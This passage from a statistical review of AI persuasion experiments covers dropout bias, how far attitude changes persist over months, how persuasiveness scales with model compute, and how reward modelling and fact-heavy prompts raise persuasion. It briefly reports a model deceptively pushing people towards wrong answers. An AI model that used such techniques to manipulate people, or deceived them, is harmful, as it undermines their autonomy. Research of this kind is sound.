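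If the people who drop out would not have changed their views, dropout changes the estimate only slightly. An effect of 10 pp among the 90 per cent who finish becomes 9 pp over everyone. Unequal dropout is a more serious problem. If the persuaded group loses 2 percentage points more of its members than the comparison group, the residual standard deviation of answers is 20 points, and the extra leavers would all have given the lowest answers, the average of those who remain would be about 1 pp too high. That error is small compared with the AI's effect over a neutral chat, but it is more than half of the gain that seems to come from a tenfold increase in computation.

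Lin and colleagues found no sign that dropout depended on which candidate the model supported, and the groups that finished were similar on more than 20 measured characteristics in each country. The similarity is the more reassuring evidence, because two groups can lose the same number of people and still become less alike, for example if Harris supporters leave when assigned the pro-Trump model and Trump supporters leave when assigned the pro-Harris one.

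In the first two experiments of the 2026 project, people assigned to human persuaders dropped out more often than those in the AI or neutral chats. If they left because the debater wasn't persuading them, their absence raises the human average and makes the AI's lead look too small. They might equally have been persuadable people who got bored waiting a minute and a half for each reply, in which case the lead looks too large. The Lee bounds allow for both possibilities, and the AI stayed ahead at both ends of the range. In the third and fourth experiments, dropout did not differ detectably between conditions.

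## The delay between conversation and measurement

The chat about free buses had an effect of 9.4 pp when measured immediately afterward, but a campaign for free buses would care more about participants' opinions on polling day. Nearly all experiments measure opinions right after the conversation, and follow-ups are rare, according to the survey by Noels and colleagues. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, lists among its limitations that it did not measure opinions again after 10 days or two months.

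### Calling people back

To measure how long persuasion lasts, researchers invite participants back and ask the same questions again. They need the comparison group back too, because opinions change for reasons other than the conversation. If a bus strike lowers everyone's support by 5 points in the meantime, both groups' averages fall by 5 points and the difference between them stays the same.

The retention share is the later effect divided by the immediate effect, both measured in the participants who return. If the effect among them was 10 pp on the day and 4 pp a month later, the share is 40 per cent. If the immediate effect over all participants was only 8 pp, because those who never came back were harder to persuade, dividing 4 by 8 would give 50 per cent and overstate the effect's durability.

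A ratio of two estimates is noisy. If $I$ is the immediate effect, $F$ the follow-up effect and $R = F/I$, the standard error of the share is roughly

$$SE_R \approx R\sqrt{\left(\frac{SE_F}{F}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{SE_I}{I}\right)^2}$$

The formula treats the two errors as independent, but they are probably positively correlated because both estimates come from the same people. If so, the formula slightly overstates the uncertainty. As an effect fades, $F$ shrinks but its standard error does not, so the share's relative uncertainty is greatest when little of the effect is left.

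If the two groups return at different rates, the share of the effect that persists can be biased even when both effects are measured on the same people. Suppose the true effect was 10 pp on the day and is 2 pp a month later, so that 20 per cent persists. In the comparison group 80 of every 100 people return, but in the persuaded group only 70 do, because ten who disliked the chatbot ignore the invitation. If those ten would have answered 16 points lower than the other 70 on both occasions, their absence raises the persuaded group's average by 2 points each time. The measured effects are then 12 and 4 pp, and the share is 33 per cent.

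Far more people drop out between surveys than during a conversation. In September 2026, 2,782 persuadees returned from the three attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), which is 69 per cent of the 4,055 in the original analysis. About 5 per cent had dropped out during the experiments. At this return rate, and with the same 20-point spread of answers as in the earlier dropout example, a gap of 2 percentage points between two groups' return rates could shift the difference between the groups by about 1.4 pp in the worst case. The team found no difference in return rates between people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human, and the AI remained ahead after reweighting and bounding for uneven dropout. The estimate of the AI's remaining effect over a neutral chat also depends on how many people in the neutral-chat group returned, and on which ones.

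### One month and ten months

The one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) covers people from their first experiment who had talked to GPT-4o and answered both times. That experiment had two sets of conversations, one on the ten YouGov stances and one on the wider set of issues, and a static-message group for the ten stances. The 2026 project followed up with its persuadees a median of 10 months after the first two experiments and 5 months after the third, when they rated the three statements again for every issue they had discussed.

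The intervals for the 2025 shares below come from the formula above. The intervals for the 2026 shares come from dividing both ends of the published interval for the later effect by the immediate effect.

| Persuasion | Immediate effect, pp | Later effect, pp | Delay | Retention share (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o chat, ten issues | 8.8 | 3.2 | 1 month | 36% (24 to 48) |
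| GPT-4o chat, wider issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1 month | 42% (32 to 52) |
| Static message by GPT-4o, ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1 month | 50% (23 to 76) |
| AI models, 2026 project | 12.9 | 1.9 | 5 to 10 months | 14% (3 to 26) |
| Human persuaders, 2026 project | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5 to 10 months | 5% (−15 to 26) |

The AI's later effect of 1.9 pp has an interval from 0.4 to 3.3, so some persuasion lasted. The humans' later effect of 0.4 pp is indistinguishable from zero, but the data are also consistent with their having kept a quarter of their original effect. The shares that remained, 14 per cent for the AI and 5 per cent for the humans, therefore don't establish that persuasion by a machine lasts longer. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) say only that the AI kept at least as large a share as the humans did. Even that result could have gone the other way, because older research on attitudes suggests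 that opinions fade faster when people change them without thinking the arguments through, and an AI that sends 294 words almost instantly gives its audience little time to object.

In the donation experiment's follow-up, about four and a half months after the conversations, persuadees received a new £1 bonus and chose again how much of it to give to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's estimated lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pp on the day of the conversations to 1.4 pp, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. If the lead had faded to 14 per cent of its original size, as the AI's effect on attitudes did, it would have been 2.1 pp, which this follow-up could not have distinguished from zero.

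A charity may not mind much if the effect of a conversation fades, because it already has the money from the first decision. Measuring donations immediately therefore captures most of what a fundraiser wants to know. The delay matters more when people act some time after the conversation, as voters usually do, because an attitude measured immediately may badly overstate the effect that remains on polling day.

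### Beliefs that stayed changed

In Costello's 2024 experiments on conspiracy beliefs, the researchers contacted participants again after about 10 days and after two months. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of research on persuasion and deception by language models, reports that the original 17 per cent difference between the treated and control groups had not significantly diminished at two months. A non-significant decline is weaker evidence that the effect lasted than a measured decline of zero, but the result is still very different from a loss of about 60 per cent in a month.

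Uneven return is an unlikely explanation, at least for the earlier follow-up. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports that 78.0 and 78.7 per cent of the two groups in the first 2024 experiment completed the survey about 12 days later. It also repeats the treatment in two new experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the second of these, a conversation with GPT-5.2 lowered belief in the chosen theory by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic such as cats and dogs. Participants gave those ratings immediately after the conversation, so the new experiments confirm the immediate effect but do not show whether it lasts.

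The conspiracy-belief experiments help explain why these beliefs might behave differently from policy attitudes. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, the drop in belief shrank from 10.9 points to 3.8. Shorter replies, a debate framing and an open admission that the AI wanted to change minds made no detectable difference. So most of the effect came from the factual content. But facts alone don't make persuasion last, since every AI in the 2026 attitude experiments also had instructions to provide facts, and its effect later fell by more than 80 per cent.

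The kind of opinion probably matters more. Someone who learns that a particular piece of evidence for a plot was false has a reason to keep the new answer, but someone who hears thirty good arguments for a housing policy will hear arguments against it from newspapers and friends in the following months. The conspiracy conversations also responded to the evidence each participant had offered. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied these features and then measured opinions again after a delay.

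An effect on an outcome further from politics also lasted, over a shorter delay. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one's beliefs may be wrong. The dialogue's effect was 0.187 on the study's scale both immediately and after 14 days, with a reported retention ratio of 1.02. But the interval for the change between the two dates runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so the data are nearly compatible with a loss of half the effect (0.094) in two weeks. A finding of "no detectable decay" in a study of this size doesn't rule out a rate of fading that would matter to a campaign.

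### How fast the effect fades

The simplest model of fading is a single exponential, in which an effect loses the same proportion of itself every month. If a share $R$ remains after $t$ months, the half-life is

$$h = t \times \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln R}$$

The shares of the GPT-4o effect that remained after one month, 36 and 42 per cent, average 39 per cent. If decay is exponential, $R$ = 0.39 after one month gives a half-life of 0.693/0.942 = 0.74 months, or about 22 days. After five months, 0.39⁵, or 0.9 per cent, of the effect should remain. After ten months, 0.008 per cent should remain, which is about 0.001 pp of a 12.9 pp effect, but the measured remainder was 1.9 pp.

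Calculating backward from the ten-month result also fails. If 14 per cent of the effect remains after ten months and the fading is a single exponential, the half-life is 3.5 months and 82 per cent should have remained after the first month. Either the fading slows with time, or the two projects measured effects that fade at different rates.

The effect could plausibly fade more slowly as time passes. If 14 per cent of it lasts indefinitely and the rest fades exponentially, the temporary part needs a half-life of about 17 days to leave 39 per cent of the total after a month. The average effect can follow this pattern if some people forget the conversation within weeks and a few change their minds for good.

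| Share of the immediate effect remaining | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single exponential through the 2025 result | 39% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| Single exponential through the 2026 result | 82% | 55% | 14% |
| Fast fading plus a lasting 14% | 39% | 16% | 14% |

The projects also differ in their models, instructions, issues and conversation length, and some of the later persuadees had already discussed the same issue in an earlier experiment.

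Some of the data that would separate these explanations already exist. The 2026 follow-up reached some people after about 5 months and others after about 10. Calculating a separate retention share for each group would be a first check on the shape of the curve, although the third experiment also used a different set of AI models. The 2026 project included ChatGPT-4o, so that model's retention share could be compared with the 2025 one if enough of the people who talked to it took part in the follow-up.

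A cleaner test would give everyone the same conversation with the same model on the same issues, then randomly assign each person to a follow-up after one, three or ten months. The three-month group would be especially informative because the curves in the table are furthest apart there, at 6, 16 and 55 per cent of the immediate effect. Asking each person only once also avoids the risk that repeated questions fix their opinions. The test would need many people, because with an immediate effect of 10 pp, telling 6 per cent from 16 means detecting a difference of 1 pp.

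### Rankings that change with the delay

Among conversations with follow-up ratings, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.6 pp on the day and 1.5 pp (interval 0.5 to 2.4) months later. The later lead is smaller than the immediate gap between random laypeople and elite debaters, and a campaign deciding whether to replace its human staff would weigh it very differently from the lead on the day.

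The ratio between the two effects moved the other way. The AI's effect was 1.8 times the humans' on the day (12.9 against 7.3) and nearly five times as large months later (1.9 against 0.4), because the humans' effect had almost vanished. A writer could therefore use the same follow-up to claim that the AI's advantage had collapsed, based on the difference, or that it had more than doubled, based on the ratio. As with the donations, the difference in points is the safer figure.

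The advantage of conversation over a static message also depends on when it is measured. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4o's advantage in conversation at 2.9 pp on the day, and their estimates for one month later imply a lead of 0.1 pp. The reduction is statistically significant, but the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out a lasting advantage. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, its margin of error is nearly 2 pp either way, which would include the 1.1 pp lead expected if both effects had faded to 39 per cent of their original size. The supplement puts the static message's immediate effect at 6.1 pp, below the 7.2 pp implied by the published 41 per cent gain from conversation. The lower figure would make that gain 49 per cent.

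Comparing effects measured after different delays can reverse their ranking. The static message had an effect of 6.1 pp on the day, while a conversation with the same model had an effect of 3.2 pp a month later. A reader who took the first figure from one paper and the second from another would conclude that a page of text is nearly twice as persuasive as a chat. The same kind of comparison would rank random laypeople, with an effect of 4.7 pp at the end of the session, above frontier models, with an effect of 1.9 pp months later.

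A reader also can't correct for the delay by multiplying an immediate effect by a standard retention share, because the available shares for conversations range from 14 per cent to about 100, depending on the subject and the delay. An immediate effect of 10 pp might shrink to about 4 pp after a month if it concerns a policy, but might stay close to 10 pp if it concerns a conspiracy theory. A study that measures only at the end of the session therefore can't be ranked against one that measures only after a month, even if they are alike in everything else.

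### More than one conversation

People who use chatbots every day may meet the same argument many times, and the cumulative effect then depends heavily on how each effect fades. Suppose a monthly conversation always adds 10 pp. If the effect fades as a single exponential with 39 per cent left after each month, the total levels off at about 16 pp just after each conversation and 6 pp just before the next. If 14 per cent of every effect instead lasts indefinitely, the total just after the twelfth conversation is about 29 pp and still rising.

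The assumption that every conversation adds the same amount is doubtful. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that the model's persuasive advantage shrank over successive attempts. Two suggested explanations are that people grew more resistant to being pushed towards wrong answers and that the model's phrasing became repetitive. People who had resisted a deceptive attempt by the model complied much less afterwards, but this did not happen with human persuaders. The decline may therefore be smaller for a chatbot that argues honestly for a policy.

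The 2026 attitude experiments can't show whether repeated conversations about an issue keep changing opinions, because persuadees who came back for more sessions within an experiment discussed a different issue each time. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) leave repeated conversations to future work, and suggest that the AI's influence outside the laboratory may depend on how often people talk to it. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a more suitable dataset. Over four weeks, each participant discussed one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) with one of four models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such data can show whether opinions keep moving from week to week. To measure how much of the movement the model caused, researchers would also need a comparison group that answered the same questions every week after chatting about something else.

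## Whether persuasion grows with model size

Comparisons between models are most reliable within a single experiment, where every model has the same comparison condition, outcome measure, issues, participants and delay. Two projects have compared enough models this way to test the popular claim that persuasion grows with model size. Leaders of AI companies have warned that models could keep becoming more persuasive. If size is the reason, a regulator could judge much of the risk from the resources used to build a model, before anyone has talked to it.

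Kobi Hackenburg led two studies of how model size affects persuasion. The earlier one tested single written messages and reported sharply diminishing returns to size, while the later one tested conversations and reported reliable gains. These results conflict less than they seem to, because both teams fitted a straight line against the logarithm of model size, and such a line can be described as either diminishing returns or steady gains.

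### One message at a time

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write three messages of about 200 words for each of ten US policy stances, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024 the team recruited 25,982 US adults. About three-quarters read one of the 720 messages, 5 per cent read a human-written message, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then rated one stance on four 0–100 items. Participants had not rated it beforehand, so the team adjusted for party, ideology and political knowledge.

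Twenty-two of the models were open, meaning researchers can download and retrain them, and had 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The team trained each on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that they would differ mainly in size. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most advanced commercial models. Their sizes are unknown, so the team assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

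A model of average size moved its readers by 5.77 pp. The slope was 1.26 pp (interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or each 2.7-fold increase in size. This corresponds to a gain of 0.87 pp for each doubling in size and 2.9 pp (1.5 to 4.3) for each tenfold increase.

A line of this kind always implies diminishing returns. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 percentage points, and so does going from 100 billion to a trillion, although the later step takes a hundred times as many extra parameters.

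To illustrate the flattening, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the random assignment gave each of the 14 smallest models only about 350 readers. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the free-bus example, the estimated difference between one of these models and Claude 3 Opus would have a margin of error of nearly 3 pp, and a true 3 pp advantage for Opus would have missed significance nearly half the time.

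The journal version of the study, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), has better evidence. It drops the word "law" from the title and compares five curves. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which levels off at the top. Extended to 3 trillion parameters, this curve adds less than 1 pp to the effect of a 300-billion-parameter model, and at 30 trillion it adds 1.25 pp. At 30 trillion, the original straight line would add 5.8 pp, and a power law might add as much as 5 pp.

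Whether the future gain is trivial or large therefore depends on the choice of curve, and the data only mildly favour one curve over another. When the team left out one model at a time and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the straight line and 1.51 for the power law. The team had not preregistered this comparison. The flattening would be sharper if the commercial models were bigger than assumed, since the same effects would then correspond to larger models. Unconfirmed reports put their size at around 1.7 trillion parameters, which would further support the log-logistic curve.

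The slope also varies by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87 pp across the ten issues and an average of 1.26. If slopes follow a bell curve, about one issue in 14 would show no gain from size. On affirmative action, the messages had small effects and larger models added little, while on veterans' healthcare both the effects and the gains from size were bigger. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could simply be because some issues are easier to persuade people on, which multiplies every model's effect. With ten issues, this variation alone gives the average slope a standard error of 0.87/√10, or 0.28, out of a total standard error of about 0.31. More participants or models would therefore barely have narrowed the interval, and the study needed more issues.

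### What the larger models did better

To find out why larger models had an advantage, the team scored every message on three yes-or-no questions: whether it was legible, addressed the assigned issue, and argued for the assigned side. They called the total, from 0 to 3, task completion. Two researchers scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8 per cent of the judgements. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96 per cent of the time and then scored the full set.

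Models that averaged 2 or less on task completion were not persuasive, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. None of the other features measured (length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language) significantly predicted persuasiveness. When the team added task completion to the regression, the slope on model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant.

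On this account, small models persuaded less because some of their messages were garbled, off topic or on the wrong side, and size helped only until a model could reliably avoid these faults. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already scored 3 out of 3 on these criteria, so a bigger model would have no room to improve.

This explanation is tentative because the team chose the analysis after seeing the data and could not randomly assign task completion scores to models. Other things that improve with size, such as argument quality, will rise with the score, so adjusting for the score will remove part of their effect too. A scale that stops at 3 also can't separate a coherent weak argument from a coherent strong one. In the preprint's abstract, the team wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage, but they softened this to a possibility in the journal version.

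### How the conversation study measured size

A chat gives a model more room than a page of 200 words, so the result for messages might not carry over. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in the 2025 experiments on UK policy stances, with 17 models that had no extra training for persuasion. They measured size by effective compute, the estimated number of arithmetic operations that went into pre-training a model (the long first stage in which it learns from text). For the open models, the published figures equal

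$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The formula makes no allowance for better data or algorithms, despite the word "effective".

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Effective compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 7.2 × 10²¹ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
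| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 billion | 4 trillion | 7.7 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | Unknown | Unknown | about 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | Unknown | Unknown | about 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok-3-beta | Unknown | Unknown | about 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

Measured by training compute, Llama 3 8B is about as big as a Qwen model with four times as many parameters, because it trained on nearly four times as much text. A slope on parameters can therefore differ from a slope on compute. The two would be equal within a family of models that all trained on the same amount of text, and the single-message slope of 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters could then be compared directly with a slope on compute. If developers increase the training text in proportion to the parameters, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute, and 2.9 pp becomes 1.45 pp per tenfold increase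 in compute.

In the first of three steps, the team estimated each model's effect against the control group in each experiment, leaving out every version trained for persuasion.

Next, they fitted a Bayesian meta-regression to these effects. A meta-regression treats each estimate as one data point, gives precise estimates more weight than noisy ones, and relates them to some characteristic of the models. In simplified form the equation is

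$$\hat{\delta}_{ms} = \alpha_s + \gamma \log_{10} C_m + \text{error}$$

where $\hat{\delta}_{ms}$ is the effect of model $m$ in experiment $s$, $C_m$ is the model's effective compute, and $\gamma$ is the gain from a tenfold increase. The term $\alpha_s$ gives each experiment its own starting level. This matters because the first experiment used ten issues for the comparison and the others used 697, so a raw difference between experiments might reflect the issues. With a separate level for each, the slope comes from comparing models tested alongside one another.

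Finally, the team checked whether a straight line was adequate by fitting a flexible curve to the same effects and comparing how well each predicted an estimate left out of the fit. The curve was not significantly better, so they kept the line. With only about 20 estimates, though, this check could easily miss a gentle flattening among the largest models.

### Three slopes

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the analysis on all the models, as they had preregistered, and then separately on two groups that differ in their post-training, the stage after pre-training that shapes how a model converses. The team had post-trained the open models themselves, on the same 100,000 general conversations, while the developers had post-trained the others by undisclosed methods.

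| Models | Gain per tenfold increase in compute, pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All | 1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
| Same post-training | 1.83 (1.42 to 2.25) |
| Post-trained by their developers | 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) |

The middle row is the best evidence that model size affects persuasion. Random assignment balances the people who talked to each model, but attributing the differences to size also requires the models to be otherwise alike. They all received the same post-training, which removes the most obvious other difference between them.

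The models in that group still differ in more than size. They come from two families, and every one trained with more than 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations is a Llama. If Meta's training text was better than Alibaba's, some of the apparent gain from size at the top of the range comes from better data. The single-message study adjusted for family and still found that persuasion increased with size.

The 0.32 comes from too little data to show that size stops mattering once a commercial laboratory has post-trained a model. The commercially post-trained group contains seven distinct models, which supply ten estimates across the three experiments. Within each experiment, their compute varies by a factor of between 12 and about 80, whereas the compute of the models with the shared post-training varies by a factor of 5,000 in the first experiment alone.

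The compute figures are also uncertain. The GPT-4.5 figure, based on remarks by industry insiders, is ten times an outside estimate for GPT-4. If such a figure is wrong by a factor of three, the model moves half a unit along the axis, and the models in the third experiment span about one unit in total. Random errors like this usually flatten the estimated slope.

Most importantly, size and post-training vary together in this group. Each developer's methods may make its models more or less persuasive, which moves them off the line for reasons unrelated to compute. A rough calculation from the published interval and the compute figures gives a typical scatter around the line of about 1.5 pp for the developers' models and about 0.75 pp for those with the same post-training.

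The slopes may still differ. A further regression estimated the difference between them at −1.39 pp, with an interval from −2.72 to −0.11. This could mean that model size matters less after heavy post-training, but it would fit equally well if the largest models in this small set happened to have less persuasive post-training. Separating these explanations would require applying several kinds of post-training to models of several sizes.

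### Two GPT-4os

The third experiment included two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the team treats as equal in compute and different only in post-training. The last column below starts from the August version and adds 1.59 pp for each tenfold increase in estimated compute.

| Model | Compute relative to GPT-4o | Measured effect, pp | Effect expected from size, pp |
|---|---|---|---|
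| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1 | 8.62 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 1 | 11.76 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 | 9.8 |
| Grok-3-beta | 12 | 9.05 | 10.3 |

The March version of GPT-4o is the most persuasive model in the table, though it is one of the two smallest. It beat both bigger models by margins that chance is unlikely to explain. Its effect over the control group is 3.14 pp larger than the August version's, and the difference is 3.50 pp in the paper's head-to-head test of the two.

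If the pooled slope holds, a model with ten times the compute of the 2025 frontier would be 1.59 percentage points more persuasive, and one with a hundred times the compute would be 3.19 points more persuasive. A change in OpenAI's post-training over seven months produced a larger gain than either. OpenAI has not explained the change in enough detail to trace the gain to a method, and nothing in the experiment indicates that OpenAI was aiming for persuasion.

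In a pilot before the single-message study, the team trained three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each on a different public dataset, and compared them with Meta's own instruction-trained version. The four did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. But the pilot had 2,325 participants, too few to detect a gap of 2 pp reliably, and all four versions were trained only to follow general instructions, so the result gives little reason to doubt the GPT-4o comparison.

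### Training and prompting for persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive through supervised fine-tuning, training them to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 pp, which was not significant.

Reward modelling worked better. The team used 56,283 conversations to train a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a given reply would persuade the person. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. On two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, this added 2.32 pp on average. On the developers' models it added 0.63 pp, perhaps because each model's drafts were similar, leaving less to choose from.

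The gain from reward modelling was especially large for the small Llama. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues put the model's effect at about 6 pp without it and about 9 pp with it, at least matching the August version of GPT-4o, which had about 50 times the compute. They conclude that people with modest resources could build highly persuasive systems. But the scorer was itself a version of GPT-4o, and it assessed a dozen drafts on every turn. The small model's result therefore depended partly on a large model, so the experiment doesn't show what a small model can do alone.

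Prompts made a difference of similar size. The best of the eight prompts asked for facts and evidence, and it beat a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.29 pp (1.84 to 2.75). The next best prompt gained 1.37 pp. Moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views, both did worse than the basic instruction.

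The effect of a prompt also depends on the model. The facts prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the March version of GPT-4o more than it helped the August version, so the gap between models depends on which prompts an experiment includes. The slopes reported above are averages over all eight prompts, and an experiment that used only the facts prompt might find different slopes.

#### Percentages beside points

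The abstract of the conversation study states that post-training and prompting raised persuasiveness "by as much as 51% and 27%". These percentages are not directly comparable with the 1.59 pp effect of size, because a percentage gain depends on the effect it starts from, as the table shows for several changes.

| Change | Gain, pp | Starting effect, pp | Gain, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32 |
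| Reward modelling, developers' models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6 |
| Facts prompt instead of basic prompt | 2.29 | 8.34 | 27 |
| Personal information about the persuadee | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5 |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | 8.62 | 41 |
| Ten times the compute | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15 |

The 27 per cent figure corresponds to the facts prompt's 2.29 pp. The 51 per cent figure is probably the small Llama's rise from about 6 to 9 pp, which is large as a percentage because the model started low. The same 3 pp rise would be a 28 per cent increase for a model with an effect of 10.6 pp. "As much as" also means both figures are best cases, whereas 1.59 pp is an average over all the models.

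Even in percentage points, whether size adds more than other methods depends on how much larger the model is. Ten times the compute adds less than the facts prompt, but a hundred times adds more. Over the whole range tested, from the smallest Qwen model to Grok-3-beta, the pooled slope implies a gain of about 7.6 pp, more than any prompt or training method achieved. Post-training and prompts matter more than size for the next step beyond the frontier because another tenfold increase in compute is expensive and a new prompt is almost free.

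### Counting claims

The number of factual claims a model makes is a rival predictor of its persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each message. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, those that elicited more claims were more persuasive, by 0.30 pp for each extra claim (0.23 to 0.38). The team estimates that the number of claims explains 44 per cent of the variation in effects across all their conditions, and 75 per cent among the developers' models.

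In the 2026 project, Hackenburg and colleagues found a tighter fit. The logarithm of the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in average effect across 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI. After adjusting for the number of claims, they detected no difference between AI and human persuaders. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did, and counting only accurate claims lowered the variation explained to 75 per cent.

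An $R^2$ of 0.89 for 13 averages is impressive but doesn't mean that claims explain 89 per cent of why individuals change their minds. The project also reports a fit of 0.89 among human persuaders alone, but the two experiments behind it had only four classes of human persuader. The fit of 0.90 among the AI conditions includes the AI limited to human speed and length, which made far fewer claims, and one such outlier can produce a high $R^2$ on its own.

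If bigger models persuaded more only because they made more claims, then at 0.30 pp per claim, the gain of 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute would take about six more claims per conversation. The largest of the models with the same post-training would have to make 23 more claims per conversation than the smallest. The average conversation in the whole study had 5.6 claims, so the number of claims can't be the full explanation.

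The 2026 project's logarithmic scale gives a different answer. Cutting the claims from 37 to 12 went with a loss of 4.2 pp, or 2.6 pp for each doubling of claims. To account for the size effect, claims would then have to rise by only 63 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute, for instance from 1.5 to about 9 over the range tested, which is believable. But the limits on the AI also shortened its messages and slowed it down, so some of the 4.2 pp may have nothing to do with claims, and the required rise is probably larger.

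Reward modelling added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models. At the rate found across prompts, that would raise their persuasive effect by about 0.35 percentage points, but the effect rose by 2.32 points. Most of the gain seems to have come from something else, such as better choice of claims or better replies to what the person had said. The number of claims therefore probably explains some of the effect of model size, but not all of it.

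A direct test would add the number of claims to the regression on compute and check whether the slope shrinks, as the single-message study did with task completion. As in that study, any variable that grows with model size could shrink the slope, even if it doesn't affect persuasion. A cleaner experiment would have models of different sizes make the same number of claims and compare their effects.

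The number of claims a model makes might also explain why persuasion flattened more with model size in the single-message study than in the conversation study. Even a large model can fit only so many facts into 200 words, but over seven turns a better-informed model can use more of what it knows. This is speculation, because the single-message study counted words but not claims.

### Newer models

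The 2026 project compared newer models with human persuaders and didn't estimate a slope on compute. Adding its six models to the right-hand end of the 2025 line would not extend the test of size, because the project used a single prompt and a different set of issues. Each model also has its own developer's post-training, the same problem that made the 0.32 so uncertain. Six more models of that kind would add little evidence about size, even with exact compute figures.

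### The strongest claim the data allow

Among open models with the same general post-training, a tenfold increase in pre-training compute is associated with about 1.8 percentage points more immediate change in attitudes to British policies (interval 1.42 to 2.25). This estimate covers models trained with 7 × 10²¹ to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. It is averaged over eight prompts and measured against people who had no persuasive conversation. The earlier study of single messages supports the direction of the effect in another country and format, though much of the gain it found may have come from improved coherence among the small models.

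At that rate, each additional percentage point takes about 3.5 times as much compute. The slope might hold for larger models, but no experiment has tested this with post-training held constant. The best-fitting curve for single messages levels off.

Compute alone is a poor guide to how persuasive a particular commercial model will be. The March 2025 and August versions of GPT-4o were the same size, but their persuasive effects differed by twice the gain associated with a tenfold increase in compute.

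## What meta-analyses find when they pool the studies

The slopes on model size came from one team that tested every model under the same rules. A meta-analysis combines results from many teams, whose studies differ in comparison condition, outcome measure, issues, participants and delay. Researchers have used meta-analyses mainly to compare how well machines and humans persuade people, and have usually found them about equally persuasive.

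Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and human communicators, although AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. The AI communicators included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. The paper appeared online just over eight months after ChatGPT's release, so most of the experiments must have used older technology, and the result is a poor guide to how persuasive language models are.

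### How random-effects pooling works

A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. It estimates the average of those true effects and how widely they spread, in four steps:

1. Convert every result to one unit, usually Hedges' *g*, with all the difficulties that conversion brings. Here a positive *g* means that the model persuaded better than the human. Each result $g_i$ also has a sampling variance $v_i$, which is roughly 4/*n* for *n* participants split evenly between two groups.
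2. Estimate τ², the variance of the true effects. If the results scatter more widely than their sampling variances can explain, the excess is the estimate of τ².
3. Give each result a weight that shrinks as its sampling variance or τ² grows.
4. Take the weighted average $\hat{\mu}$ and its standard error.

$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2} \qquad \hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum w_i g_i}{\sum w_i} \qquad SE = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}$$

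Adding τ² makes the weights more equal. Without it, a study of 4,500 people would count 15 times as much as a study of 300. If τ is 0.11, the larger study counts only about twice as much, because it is still only one sample from the range of possible experiments.

The confidence interval around $\hat{\mu}$ describes the average. Someone planning a new study needs a prediction interval, which is the range in which the new study's true effect would probably fall:

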